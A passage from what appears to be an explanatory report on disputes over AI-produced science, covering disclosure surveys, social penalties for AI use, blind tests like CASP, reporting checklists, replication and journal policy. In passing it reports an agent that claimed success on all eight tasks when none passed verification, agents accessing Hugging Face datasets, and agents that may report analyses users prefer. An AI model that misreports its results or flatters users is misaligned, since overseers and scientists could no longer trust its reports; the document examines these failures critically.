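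Company announcements make this worse, because people often take them as the claims of the academics who use AI every day. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) object to headlines of the form "AI scientist discovers X", which give a program credit that belongs partly to the people who collected the data and ran the experiments. They also describe two standards of success. A machine-learning researcher may be satisfied when a model predicts a protein's stability accurately, while a biologist wants to know which amino acids make it stable. Each can think the other has missed the point. Channing and Ghosh both work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and could gain if scientists turned away from closed ones, but their argument about credit doesn't depend on that.

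People also argue more bitterly when their livelihood is at stake. In a 2026 Nature poll, nearly 60 per cent of the scientists who responded felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane, told the journal of a "passive push" to adopt it. He had used a language model to extract data from published articles, which made his study feasible, but the model made mistakes.

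Biologists' status is also at risk. In *What is biology research for?*, Blekhman (2026), a geneticist at the University of Chicago, observes that writing a paper no longer requires doing science. Biologists have built careers on papers, and if anyone can generate one, readers have reason to suspect honest authors too. Blekhman asks the field to state what its research is for before it decides how to respond. This criticizes the field's norms without accusing anyone.

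In 2021 Steve Rathje and colleagues analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing political side was associated with about two-thirds higher odds that people shared the post. The study covered politics and found only a correlation, but posts about "AI hypesters" or "AI haters" refer to an opposing side in much the same way.

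The two camps may also be reading different sites. Shiffman (2025) surveyed scientists about the move from X, formerly Twitter, to Bluesky, which many had made partly because of harassment. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) remarked that AI researchers had stayed on X and would not move to places where they "would just be criticized", though this is only one person's impression. Lampa (2026) writes in *We need more science in the judgment of AI* that people on X get excited about a program's impressive result without first deciding what would count as a failure, so their expectations adapt to whatever comes out.

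Secrecy pushes critics towards motives more directly, because a critic who can't test a system can only argue about whether to trust its maker, as in Mario Rodríguez Mestre's dispute with Anthropic over his drafts. In the exchange that Binz and colleagues organised, a group led by the psychologist Marco Marelli noted that scientists widely use language models whose training data nobody has disclosed. It is hard to estimate how well these models really perform, since that data may include the test answers.

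### What researchers think, and what they disclose

Surveys suggest that many researchers belong to neither camp. In the Nature poll, 48 per cent of 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI overall, 30 per cent positive and 22 per cent neutral. But nearly half said its effect on research depended on how people used the tools. Tools built for particular scientific tasks were more popular than general chatbots. The American Institute of Physics surveyed 2,106 people, many of them physical scientists, and reports that most of those who named AI as a top concern expected both benefit and harm.

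The Nature figures probably overstate hostility, because the journal posted its poll online and anyone interested could answer. In that 2026 poll, 34 per cent of respondents said they never used AI tools. In June 2024 two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, surveyed their employees, and only 22 per cent of the 6,215 researchers who completed the survey never used AI. All employees were invited, and the researchers who took part were broadly representative, according to 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*. AI use has grown since then. Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research* reports that the publisher Wiley found 62 per cent of researchers using it in 2025, up from 45 per cent a year earlier. The Nature poll therefore probably attracted people who dislike AI, though differences between countries may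 explain some of the gap.

Less is known about biologists. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of generative AI by academic biomedical researchers* found that these researchers were open to generative AI and experimenting with it, but very few used it extensively, mainly because they doubted its accuracy. A Japanese series for life scientists, *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, cites a publisher's survey of about 5,000 researchers in which life scientists were the most cautious field. It also cites a preprint on the vocabulary of about 1.19 million biomedical papers, which estimated that 89 per cent of those from December 2025 contained an excess of the phrases that language models favour. Light editing with AI would leave the same traces, so this doesn't mean that AI wrote those papers. But it does make the lack of an AI statement in a biology paper weak evidence that nobody used AI.

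Many researchers do not disclose their use of AI. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey of 1,017 researchers, 69 per cent used AI at least occasionally, and one third had never disclosed any use when publishing (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026, *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*). Some of that third may have had nothing to disclose. In medicine, only 9 per cent had never disclosed AI use and 70 per cent always did, compared with 34 per cent who always did in science and engineering. The committee whose rules many medical journals follow has asked authors to declare AI use since 2023, so clear rules may explain the difference better than less hostility towards AI use.

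People who admit to using AI risk being judged more harshly for it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) showed this in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, which reports four experiments with 4,439 participants and predictions registered in advance.

1. In the first experiment, participants imagined using either AI or another kind of help at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier and less competent.
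2. Other participants then judged descriptions of employees, and they did rate AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than people who had help from other sources or none.
3. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves chose AI users less often.
4. The last experiment traced the penalty mainly to perceived laziness, and found that it shrank when AI clearly suited the task.

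Jessica Reif told PsyPost that she began the work after employees described hesitating to use AI because of how colleagues would react, not because of the quality of its output (*People who use AI may pay a social price*).

Other experiments partly agree. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and told some that the engineer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people criticised using AI for technical jobs such as coding far less than using it for personal ones. A biologist may therefore lose less respect for having AI write an analysis script than for having it write a student's reference.

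None of these experiments tested biologists in a laboratory setting, and the evidence that biologists in particular hide their use of AI because they fear their colleagues is anecdotal. The experiments show a penalty among other groups, and the surveys show that many researchers don't disclose, but nobody has shown that the penalty is why they don't. Some researchers may not know the rules. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* reports widespread uncertainty about what needs disclosing among the more than 5,000 researchers in an earlier Nature survey. An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving some authors clear rules and others a promise that reviewers would not see their answers, then comparing how many in each group disclosed.

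### How insults affect readers

Hostility also changes how onlookers judge the science. In 2014 Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read the same neutral blog post about nanosilver, a germ-killing material. Some saw civil comments below it, and others saw comments that made similar points with insults. Supporters and opponents of the technology disagreed more about its risks when the comments were insulting.

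Aggressive language also hurts the speaker who uses it. Lars König and Regina Jucks had participants watch a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. Viewers found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible, and felt they had learned less.

People still attack motives, possibly because it works. Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students, and then 199 other adults, a series of scientific claims paired with attacks on either the evidence or the scientist. The personal attacks could lower belief in a claim about as much as criticism of its evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered it as much as an allegation of fraud. A critic can therefore make readers doubt an AI result by mentioning who paid for it, without doing the weeks of checking that de Crécy-Lagard's team did. Readers persuaded this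 way will wrongly doubt a company's claims when they are true.

### Does civility protect companies?

Some critics distrust any appeal for a better tone. AI companies have press offices and large budgets, while the people who check their claims are mostly unpaid. Rules of politeness tend to help whoever already has an audience, because the critic's anger becomes the offence. Patient criticism often goes unread, as the small readership of the DeepECtransformer critique suggests, whereas an outcry took Galactica offline in three days. Companies also gain from exaggeration, so their motives matter.

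Most of this is right, and it's a good argument against policing tone. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it can't replace the check. Interested parties are sometimes correct, as the contract laboratories' results for Claude's protein binders showed. Angry criticism can also be specific and still attract attention, as Harrington's widely shared post on ART did.

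Luccioni and LaCroix, who are severe critics of the industry, think that vague attacks help it. Protesters who treat "AI" as one powerful, autonomous thing repeat the industry's own advertising and help to shift responsibility from the company to the machine. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into datasets hosted by Hugging Face, and Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents drew attention away from an ordinary question about a company's security. They argue from examples and don't measure the effect. Some of the opposition they describe has also hurt companies, since several cities and states have paused the construction of data centres, but those campaigns made specific complaints, including about electricity and water.

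Hostility towards a group also tends to reach its weaker members first. A large company can withstand online attacks much more easily than a doctoral student who admits in a methods section that a chatbot wrote the code. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes the reaction to a developer who openly shared a collection of Bluesky posts for research. Critics fairly complained that the people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this. The developer also received death threats, and withdrew the data and apologised within twelve hours. Anyone watching could conclude that it was safer to collect the same data without announcing it.

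People would be much less tempted to guess at companies' motives if the companies let outsiders test their systems. A company that refuses deserves little benefit of the doubt.

### Formats that worked better

The exchange in PNAS shows that opponents can disagree sharply without becoming hostile. The organisers invited four groups of scientists with different views on large language models, and each group wrote a statement and then replied to the others in the same paper.

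| Group | Position | Main reply to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schulz and colleagues | Working with a language model is like working with a capable but fallible research assistant | The models do more than imitate patterns of words, and could even help to choose research topics |
| Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West | The models are overhyped, and small tools built for one task will usually do better | More papers don't amount to more understanding |
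| Marco Marelli and colleagues | Scientists should use the models openly and take responsibility for the results | Assistants can explain their mistakes and learn from them, and the models can't do so in the same way |
| Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman | AI can take over much of the work, but people should choose the problems and understand the answers | Only people can be accountable, so AI should remain a tool |

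The replies were sharp. Schulz's group had reported that the quality of its laboratories' work rose after they adopted large language models. Bender, Bergstrom and West answered that if science were a paper factory, they too "would indulge in LLM euphoria". But they also explained why they thought papers were a poor measure of progress, and the other side could respond to that argument.

In a single paper that all the authors signed, Schulz's group stated that GPT-4 had written the first draft of its contribution from meeting notes, and Bender's group argued that using a model for first drafts breaks the rules against plagiarism, because nobody can trace where its sentences came from. Both groups agreed that science needed no new rules. Schulz's group said existing rules already make authors responsible for their work, and Bender's group said those rules already forbid the uses it objected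 to.

The exchange had limits. Most participants study minds or language, though Bergstrom is a biologist. Nobody announced a change of mind. The groups disagreed mainly about what the models can do, which a debate can't settle, and the models have improved greatly since then.

In adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents first write down what each side predicts and which results would count against it. They then agree on the method, often with a neutral party to collect the data, and commit to publishing whatever comes out. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this with an independent team that recorded brain activity in 256 people. The results, published in Nature in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. The method didn't stop hostility from outside. In 2023, after the team presented early results, 124 researchers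 signed a letter that called one of the theories pseudoscience.

The dispute over cell models would suit this method because the two sides disagree about which metric is fair. They could choose the metric and baselines together while a third laboratory measured gene changes that no model had seen, so neither could blame the scoring afterwards. This would probably not make either side give up its position. Nelson Cowan and colleagues reported in 2020, after several years of joint experiments on memory, that such work seldom makes senior scientists abandon their theories. It does bring the theories closer together, because they all have to account for the same results.

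## What would make claims about AI-produced science checkable

Opponents who agree on a joint test still need access to what they are testing. A claim is checkable if outsiders have enough information and access to find out whether it is true. Scientists have proposed several norms that would make more claims checkable, and each would have helped in a past dispute.

| Norm | Who has to act | Where it would have helped |
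|---|---|---|
| Disclose how the work was done | Authors and AI developers | Anthropic's two accounts of how far people directed the ART search |
| Give outsiders code, weights and data | AI developers | AlphaGenome, which one outside group could test on only a single task |
| Run blind tests | Organisers who don't compete | The cell models that beat only weak baselines |
| Complete a reporting checklist | Authors, with editors checking the answers | The enzyme "discoveries" that were already in the training data |
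| Pay for independent replication | Funders and outside laboratories | The A-Lab's X-ray analysis |
| Match the wording to the evidence | Authors and press officers | The word "novel" in the A-Lab paper's title |
| Make such norms a condition of publication | Journals | AlphaFold 3, which Nature published without its code |

### Disclosing how the work was done

A paper normally describes only the analysis that worked. Authors who use an AI agent should also publish the exact model version, the prompts, the logs, the number of runs and every point where a person intervened.

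The number of runs affects how strong a statistical result is. Researchers who try m analyses can keep the overall risk of a false success at about 5 per cent by holding each analysis to a stricter threshold:

threshold = 0.05 / m

In the audit of Kosmos, 0.39 per cent of random genes did as well as CDO1, the gene that Kosmos had linked to radiation response. The threshold for passing falls as more genes are tested. It is 0.42 per cent for 12 genes, and the result passes only if Kosmos tested 12 or fewer. A published log would have shown how many it tested.

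People have the same freedom to choose among analyses. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, cite an experiment in which 71 research teams received the same data on immigration and public support for welfare programmes. Teams tended to find that immigration increased support if they favoured it and reduced support if they opposed it. An agent could likewise report the analysis its user would prefer.

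*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives an example of a thorough record. The agent had to file its plans before running the experiments, and it could add to the record but not rewrite it. The record contains every human instruction, the cost and content of every call to a language model, and the evidence for each claim, with exploratory claims marked. It also contains a digital fingerprint of each file, so later changes can be detected. One command regenerates all the reported numbers and figures without using AI. The local computing ran on one laptop, so keeping such a record need not be expensive.

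A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so nobody can count on repeating an agent's run exactly. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers keep the data, scripts and output that others need to regenerate the results without AI. In the ART search, for example, anyone can examine the DNA, even if no other team ever reproduces the path that the agents took.

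*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) contains a template in which researchers commit to their methods in advance. They have to name the exact version of the model and the date they used it, because a company may change a model without changing its name. Authors can't always publish full logs, because these may contain patients' details or unpublished ideas. In such cases, *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews done with AI, suggests that authors publish representative or anonymised examples and state what outsiders can't reproduce.

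The psychologists Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek try to make disclosure nearly effortless with ACORN, a checklist of 17 core items and 5 optional ones. The researchers' agent drafts the answers from its conversation history, and the researchers then correct and approve them. The answers identify who made each decision and where people disagreed with the agent. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek developed the checklist with the help of an agent, which also came up with the acronym, and published a completed form for that work.

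ACORN's weakness is that the agent that did the work also drafts the account of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Researchers who approve a draft without checking it against the logs may repeat such errors under their own names. ACORN makes the transcripts optional, but editors would have more reason to trust the form if authors attached them.

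The same survey examined what the developers of 24 research systems had disclosed by mid-2026.

| What developers disclosed | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Number of attempts and how they chose among them | 67% |
| Logs or settings needed to repeat a run | 38% |
| How they checked that a result was new | 38% |

Most of these systems do computer science, and biology may differ. In the survey, two readers often disagreed about the entries on selection and novelty, so those figures are rough. The finding that developers release code much more often than logs is more reliable.

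### Access to code, weights and data

To check a model thoroughly, outsiders need its code to see how it works, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to run it on their own tests, and its training data to look for data leakage.

AlphaFold 3 became the test case for access when Nature published Google DeepMind's paper in May 2024 without the program's code. Readers got pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) and a web server limited to ten predictions a day. The paper claimed that the program could model how proteins bind to drug-like molecules, but the server didn't accept new ones. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for the journal, asked for the code several times and never received it.

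In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to Nature, Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and colleagues wrote that this amount of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but fell short of scientific standards. They expected that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

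Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish AlphaFold3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts some exceptions to open code and weighs several factors, including biosecurity. ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* replied that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason.

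After more than 500 people had signed, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They kept the promise. Goddard (2024) reported in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* on 11 November that anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply and wait two or three days.

The protest worked, but the published description turned out to be more useful than the critics had feared. Other groups built similar models, and some came close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. One open model, Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can also predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

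In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page technical report that it published itself. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called the system a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told Nature that the company had no plans to reveal those details. Journals can't enforce their rules on work that a company publishes elsewhere.

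Other developers have released their models openly. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released a set of protein models in May 2026. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes a fully open program for predicting how proteins bind drug-like molecules, which came out in August with 717 new measured structures for testing such predictions. But many models that developers call open include little beyond the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of AI models in general and found that none included a full account of the training data. Anyone can test such a model, but outsiders can't be sure that the test answers weren't in its training data.

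Research that depends on a closed model can become impossible to repeat if the model becomes unavailable. The US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Until then, nobody outside the company could have repeated a study that relied on them. Companies also routinely retire old models. Open weights would solve this, because anyone can keep a copy. Researchers who must use a closed model can at least save its outputs and write code that reproduces their results from them.

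### Blind tests and how CASP works

Biologists accepted AlphaFold's success in 2020 largely because DeepMind had no control over the test. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has run every two years since 1994. CASP (2026) describes the seventeenth round, which worked as follows:

1. Laboratories that were about to determine a structure offered it as a target. They agreed to keep it out of papers, preprints, talks and public databases until the predictions were in.
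2. The organisers released only the sequences. For proteins that work in clusters, they first withheld the number of copies in each cluster, then gave it out and let teams try again.
3. Teams submitted up to five models of each target. Those working by hand had about two weeks.
4. The laboratories sent the organisers their measured structures by 1 September.
5. Independent assessors compared the models with the measurements. They could not compete in the category they judged, and entrants could not contact them.
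6. The organisers planned to publish all the predictions and scores at the end of November. Any team that had not described its method would get no talk at the conference.

The usual score for a single protein is the GDT. After aligning the predicted and measured structures, assessors work out the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) They then average the four percentages:

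GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 70 per cent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2 and all of them within 4 would score (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a model that scores about 90 comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. Its typical backbone error was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

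AlphaFold's result was so good that some of the organisers wondered if DeepMind had cheated. Andrei Lupas, an assessor from the Max Planck Society, set an extra task that nobody had solved, so DeepMind could not have obtained the answer in advance. His laboratory had spent ten years trying to work out the structure of a membrane protein from a microbe, but could not interpret its X-ray data. With AlphaFold's model, his group solved the structure in half an hour.

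CASP costs little for what it does. Its US government grant was $638,990 in the 2023 financial year, according to NIH RePORTER's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. At that rate, the grant comes to about $1.3 million per two-year round, or roughly $11 for each of the more than 120,000 models submitted in 2024. Measuring the structures is the expensive part, but CASP doesn't pay for it because laboratories were already doing it. The contest nearly lost its funding in 2025, as Kamayani Gupta recalled when interviewing Thomas.

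The 2024 round of CASP also found that deep learning was usually no better than older methods at predicting the structures of RNA and DNA, though some developers had said it had solved the problem. The organisers now look for targets that AlphaFold 3 models badly, so a poor score in the 2026 round would be weak evidence of how well programs do on ordinary proteins.

Blind tests also stop being fair once models can train on the answers. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, recounts that general-purpose language models recently beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds when tested under the same conditions. But the answers to those rounds have been public for decades, and the models may have memorised them. For the same reason, the 717 new structures released with OpenBind-0 can be a fair test only for models trained before the structures were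 released.

Independent organisers are useful even for tests that aren't blind. Arjun Krishnan, a computational biologist, suggests in *Five Things (May 23, 2026)* that developers tend to win on benchmarks they design themselves, so the best model is usually the one that comes second across many papers.

The Virtual Cell Challenge shows that CASP's design can work elsewhere in biology. The design needs many questions with measured answers that someone is willing to keep secret, and a score that competitors accept. Nobody can run a blind test of what ART does, because nobody has the answer. Researchers have to check such findings by the other norms.

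### Reporting checklists

Two checklists already cover machine learning in ordinary research. A group of European bioinformaticians published DOME (data, optimisation, model and evaluation) in Nature Methods in 2021. Researchers who use it state, for example, how they kept test data separate from training data and which simpler methods they compared theirs with. REFORMS, published in Science Advances in 2024, has 32 questions and applies to any science that uses machine learning. Its 19 authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had surveyed data leakage the year before.

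A careful team should be able to complete either form in a few hours. The questions would catch leakage and missing baselines, since authors who have to explain how they separated their data may notice that they didn't. The forms wouldn't catch a wrong answer that an author believes is right.

Evidence from older checklists suggests that enforcement matters more than the questions. In a randomised trial at the journal PLOS ONE, published in 2019, editors requested a completed checklist for some animal studies but not others. None of the accepted papers in either group met all the checklist's requirements. Nature's journals had more success after 2013, when their editors began to follow up on the answers. Before the change, none of 203 papers reported all of four basic safeguards, such as blinding and random assignment. Afterwards about one in six did, while comparable papers in other journals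 barely improved.

Biology journals do not generally require DOME or REFORMS, and both predate the widespread use of agents. ACORN covers agents but has less guidance on data leakage, so a study that used an agent to train a model would need two checklists.

### Independent replication

A checklist can't show whether an experiment would work in another laboratory. Someone has to repeat it, preferably a group with no stake in the result.

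The problem is finding someone to pay for the tests. Ginkgo's tests of the ART enzymes cost $14,000, which is cheap for laboratory work, because they used standard methods and no animals. A project that finished in 2021 had planned to repeat 193 influential cancer experiments from 53 papers. In eight years it completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the original authors had left out details or did not help.

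Several schemes now pay for checks on research. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health started a program that pays contract laboratories to repeat promising early-stage work. That year the University of Bern started ERROR, which pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to search a published paper for mistakes, with a bonus for serious ones. Software companies have long paid outsiders in the same way to find security flaws. These two schemes reach very few papers, and neither specialises in AI.

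In DeepTech's *AI做出的科学发现，谁来证明它是对的？* (2026), a report on a round table in Shanghai, Tong Xie, a materials scientist at the University of New South Wales, draws three rules for such checks from the A-Lab dispute. Researchers should settle what counts as success before the experiment. They should not let the same AI system propose a material and judge whether the attempt worked, because its blind spots would then affect both steps. They should repeat the work on different equipment. Xie's team is running the same chemistry experiments in five countries to find out whether failures come from the model or the laboratory.

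Repeating an experiment under more realistic conditions is often more useful than copying it exactly. In the case of the enzyme predictions, another laboratory that repeated the YciO experiment would have seen the same trace of activity in the test tube and could have drawn the same wrong conclusion. Shuyi Zhang, a protein designer at Tsinghua University, told the round table that enzymes that do well in a test tube often disappoint in cells, so his group now tests them in the cells where they will have to work.

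### Wording claims to match the evidence

The easiest norm to adopt needs no new data. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) argues that a successful test does not settle how much a researcher may claim. He proposes that every AI-assisted result come with a statement of both the claim the evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't.

| Kind of AI system | Supported claim | Stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support |
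|---|---|---|
| Structure predictor | The model, or a named test, supports this structure | An experiment has shown what the protein does |
| System of agents that proposes drugs | The drug had an effect under the reported laboratory conditions | The drug is a proven treatment |
| System that writes papers | It automates much of the work in a limited computational setting | It can make discoveries in any field |
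| Robot laboratory | It made the target by the stated criteria | The material is new or ready for use |

Li, a computational biologist in Tokyo, expresses the problem as a subtraction:

gap = evidence the claim requires − evidence available

On the four-level scale from computed score (1) to practical use (4), a press release that announces a treatment after a test in a dish needs level 4 evidence but has only level 2, a gap of 2. The authors can close the gap by gathering more evidence, weakening the claim, or limiting it to the conditions they tested. They can also state the claim as a possibility.

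The numbers look more exact than they are, because someone has to judge which level a claim requires, and earlier sections showed how much people disagree about that. Li's paper is a conceptual argument, and nobody has tested whether the paired statements change what readers believe. Their main value may be to prevent what Li calls claim drift, in which each retelling is slightly stronger than the last. A journalist who had a written statement of which claim the evidence doesn't support would be less likely to print that claim by accident.

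Developers could build agents that track the evidence for their own claims. *Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a running list of its hypotheses, the rival explanations and the evidence for each, and treats a claim as provisional until the evidence is good enough. On 40 real datasets, it produced 23 per cent more claims rated both well supported and valuable than its closest competitor. However, another language model rated the claims, and language models are poor judges of scientific ideas. Specialists should check a sample of such an agent's claims before anyone relies on it.

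Careful wording is already fairly common in technical reports. Anthropic's report on its protein binders was worded more carefully than the public announcement, so the norm of careful wording has to cover press releases too, where nobody enforces it.

### What journals require

Only journals can impose these norms on authors in general, because scientists need publications. By late 2026, the five largest publishers, which together issued more than 2.2 million articles in 2025, all required authors to disclose their use of AI. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek note that authors report it in different ways and often not at all. Journals can't easily detect omissions, so disclosure rules work mainly on people who would have been honest anyway.

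Nature published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026 with an accompanying editorial. *Five Things* ends by encouraging scientists to explore what AI systems can do but also to resist the hype, and adds that "not every grant proposal need include an AI project". The critique by Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett called for urgent guard rails. The editorial's advice is sensible, but it is aimed at scientists and funders, and a reviewer who wants to see an agent's logs needs a rule from the journal.

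The AlphaFold 3 dispute suggests that the most useful rule would be to let reviewers run a program in confidence, even when a journal doesn't require its code to be made public. Nature had a policy on sharing code but made an exception for AlphaFold 3. Under this rule, Dunbrack could have tested the claims about new molecules before publication. Companies would give up very little, since reviewers already keep manuscripts secret.

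Journals also need to publish well-founded critiques of their own papers and link them to the originals, so that readers of a paper see them. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard contacted the enzyme paper's authors and then Nature Communications, and Thomas says her critique was rejected several times before another journal published it. Editors have little reason to publish such critiques, because they draw attention to the journal's mistakes.

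### Objections to openness

Companies object that they can't give away what they sell. Isomorphic has agreements with drugmakers that could be worth billions of pounds, and a published model would help its rivals. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argued that a restricted paper is better than none. That is a fair point, because strict rules could push companies to publish only on their own websites.

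But a company can keep a model secret and still let others test it, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a blind test, though it is a good reason to withhold weights. An outside group could send Isomorphic the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, along with new drug-like molecules, and a third party could score the predictions. The test would show whether IsoDDE is as accurate as Isomorphic Labs (2026) says without revealing how it works. It would not show how much of that accuracy comes from private data, which other developers would like to know.

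The biosecurity objection is more serious, since nobody can recall weights after publishing them. A model that designs useful proteins might help someone design a dangerous one. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make the model safer to publish. In 2025 James Black and colleagues tested this precaution by training Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect people. The model regained some of the missing ability, but it was still only slightly better than guessing at identifying mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Further training can therefore undo at least part of the precaution. On this evidence the danger was still small in 2025, but stronger models could increase it.

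A middle course is to give access only to researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified, much as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3's weights. According to *Five Things*, specialists at a January 2026 workshop organised by RAND and Helena proposed a voluntary credential system for this field, along with defences that don't depend on secrecy, such as air filtration and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Credentials would let independent scientists check a risky model without making it public, but they would exclude some honest researchers, especially those without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

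Some researchers fear that checks will slow publication. Disclosure and careful wording take only hours, but replication can take months or years, and more patients die if that delays a good treatment. Authors can avoid most of the delay by publishing early with a modest claim and strengthening it as evidence arrives. Skipping the checks can also waste time, as it did for anyone who relied on the A-Lab paper in the two years before its correction.

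Small groups have a stronger complaint, because a company can assign staff to prepare logs and code, while a doctoral student has to do it alone. Channing and Ghosh point out that universities give little credit for such work when they hire or promote people. Having an agent draft the checklists would reduce the burden, and so would matching the requirements to the claim. A student who reports a pattern would publish the data and script, while a company that announces a discovery would also provide logs and pay for a replication. Closed models also hurt small groups, which can't afford to train their own.

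The hardest objection is that there will be too many papers to check. An AI system can write a manuscript in hours, while a specialist may need weeks to verify it. Li describes this imbalance as a ratio: the capacity to generate ideas and predictions, divided by the capacity to test them and adjust the claims. When the ratio is far above 1, unchecked claims pile up. The ratio is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for biology.

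It may be affordable to check a sample of papers, even though checking all of them is impossible. One paper in a hundred from the five largest publishers would be about 22,400 papers a year. At the price of Ginkgo's tests, replicating them would cost about $314 million, less than 1 per cent of the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health. This is only a rough estimate, because many of those papers contain no laboratory work and most experiments cost more than Ginkgo's. Auditors would do best to focus on claims that other people are about to build on.

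AI could do some of the checking. In a study summarised in *Five Things*, 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, outscored the top-rated human reviewer on overall quality. The AI reviewers raised more important points than the humans but were wrong more often. They were good at checking code and rigour and poor at placing a paper in the context of its field. An AI reviewer might have spotted that DeepECtransformer's "new" functions were already in UniProt. It would have been less likely to know why YciO could not do TsaC's job, although de Crécy-Lagard had published the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* also cites audits which found that AI reviewers give inflated marks to papers written by language models. Journals could use AI reviewers to check code and data, provided that a different system wrote the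 paper, and leave specialists the questions that only they are likely to ask.

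## How to read an AI-driven paper, with one example worked through

Journals and companies may take years to adopt better rules, but readers can already check a lot with the paper, its supplement and a search engine.

1. Write down the exact claim in the authors' words.
2. Find its rung on the ladder of claims (computed score, measured effect, known mechanism or practical use), and the rung that the evidence reaches.
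3. Ask what a simple method or an expert would have achieved.
4. Look for data leakage or earlier publication.
5. Count the attempts.
6. Check the controls and who ran the tests.
7. List the choices that people made.
8. Rewrite the claim so that the evidence supports it.

Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how students at the University of Washington did much of this in spring 2026. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, gave ten teams its agent AutoDiscovery, which searches a dataset for patterns and ranks them by how much they differ from what it predicted. A surprising pattern can be a discovery, a coincidence or a fault in the data, and the students had to work out which. One team's leading result suggested that routine tests on lithium batteries wear them out. The team recognised that it had only a correlation and would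 need a controlled experiment to show a cause.

The paper on Robin, FutureHouse's AI scientist, is a good one to practise on because Robin's makers published their prompts, drug doses and a human analysis of the same data. The preprint appeared in May 2025 and the Nature version a year later.

### The disease and the cell test

Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces. A layer of support cells, the retinal pigment epithelium, lies behind the retina's light-sensing cells. Every day the light-sensing cells shed their worn tips, which the support cells swallow and digest in a process called phagocytosis. If the support cells don't fully digest the tips, waste builds up and can harm them. In the wet form, abnormal blood vessels also grow and leak. The dry form makes up more than 80 per cent of cases, according to Tran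 in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. American regulators have approved two drugs that slow the advanced stage of the dry form, but neither restores lost sight.

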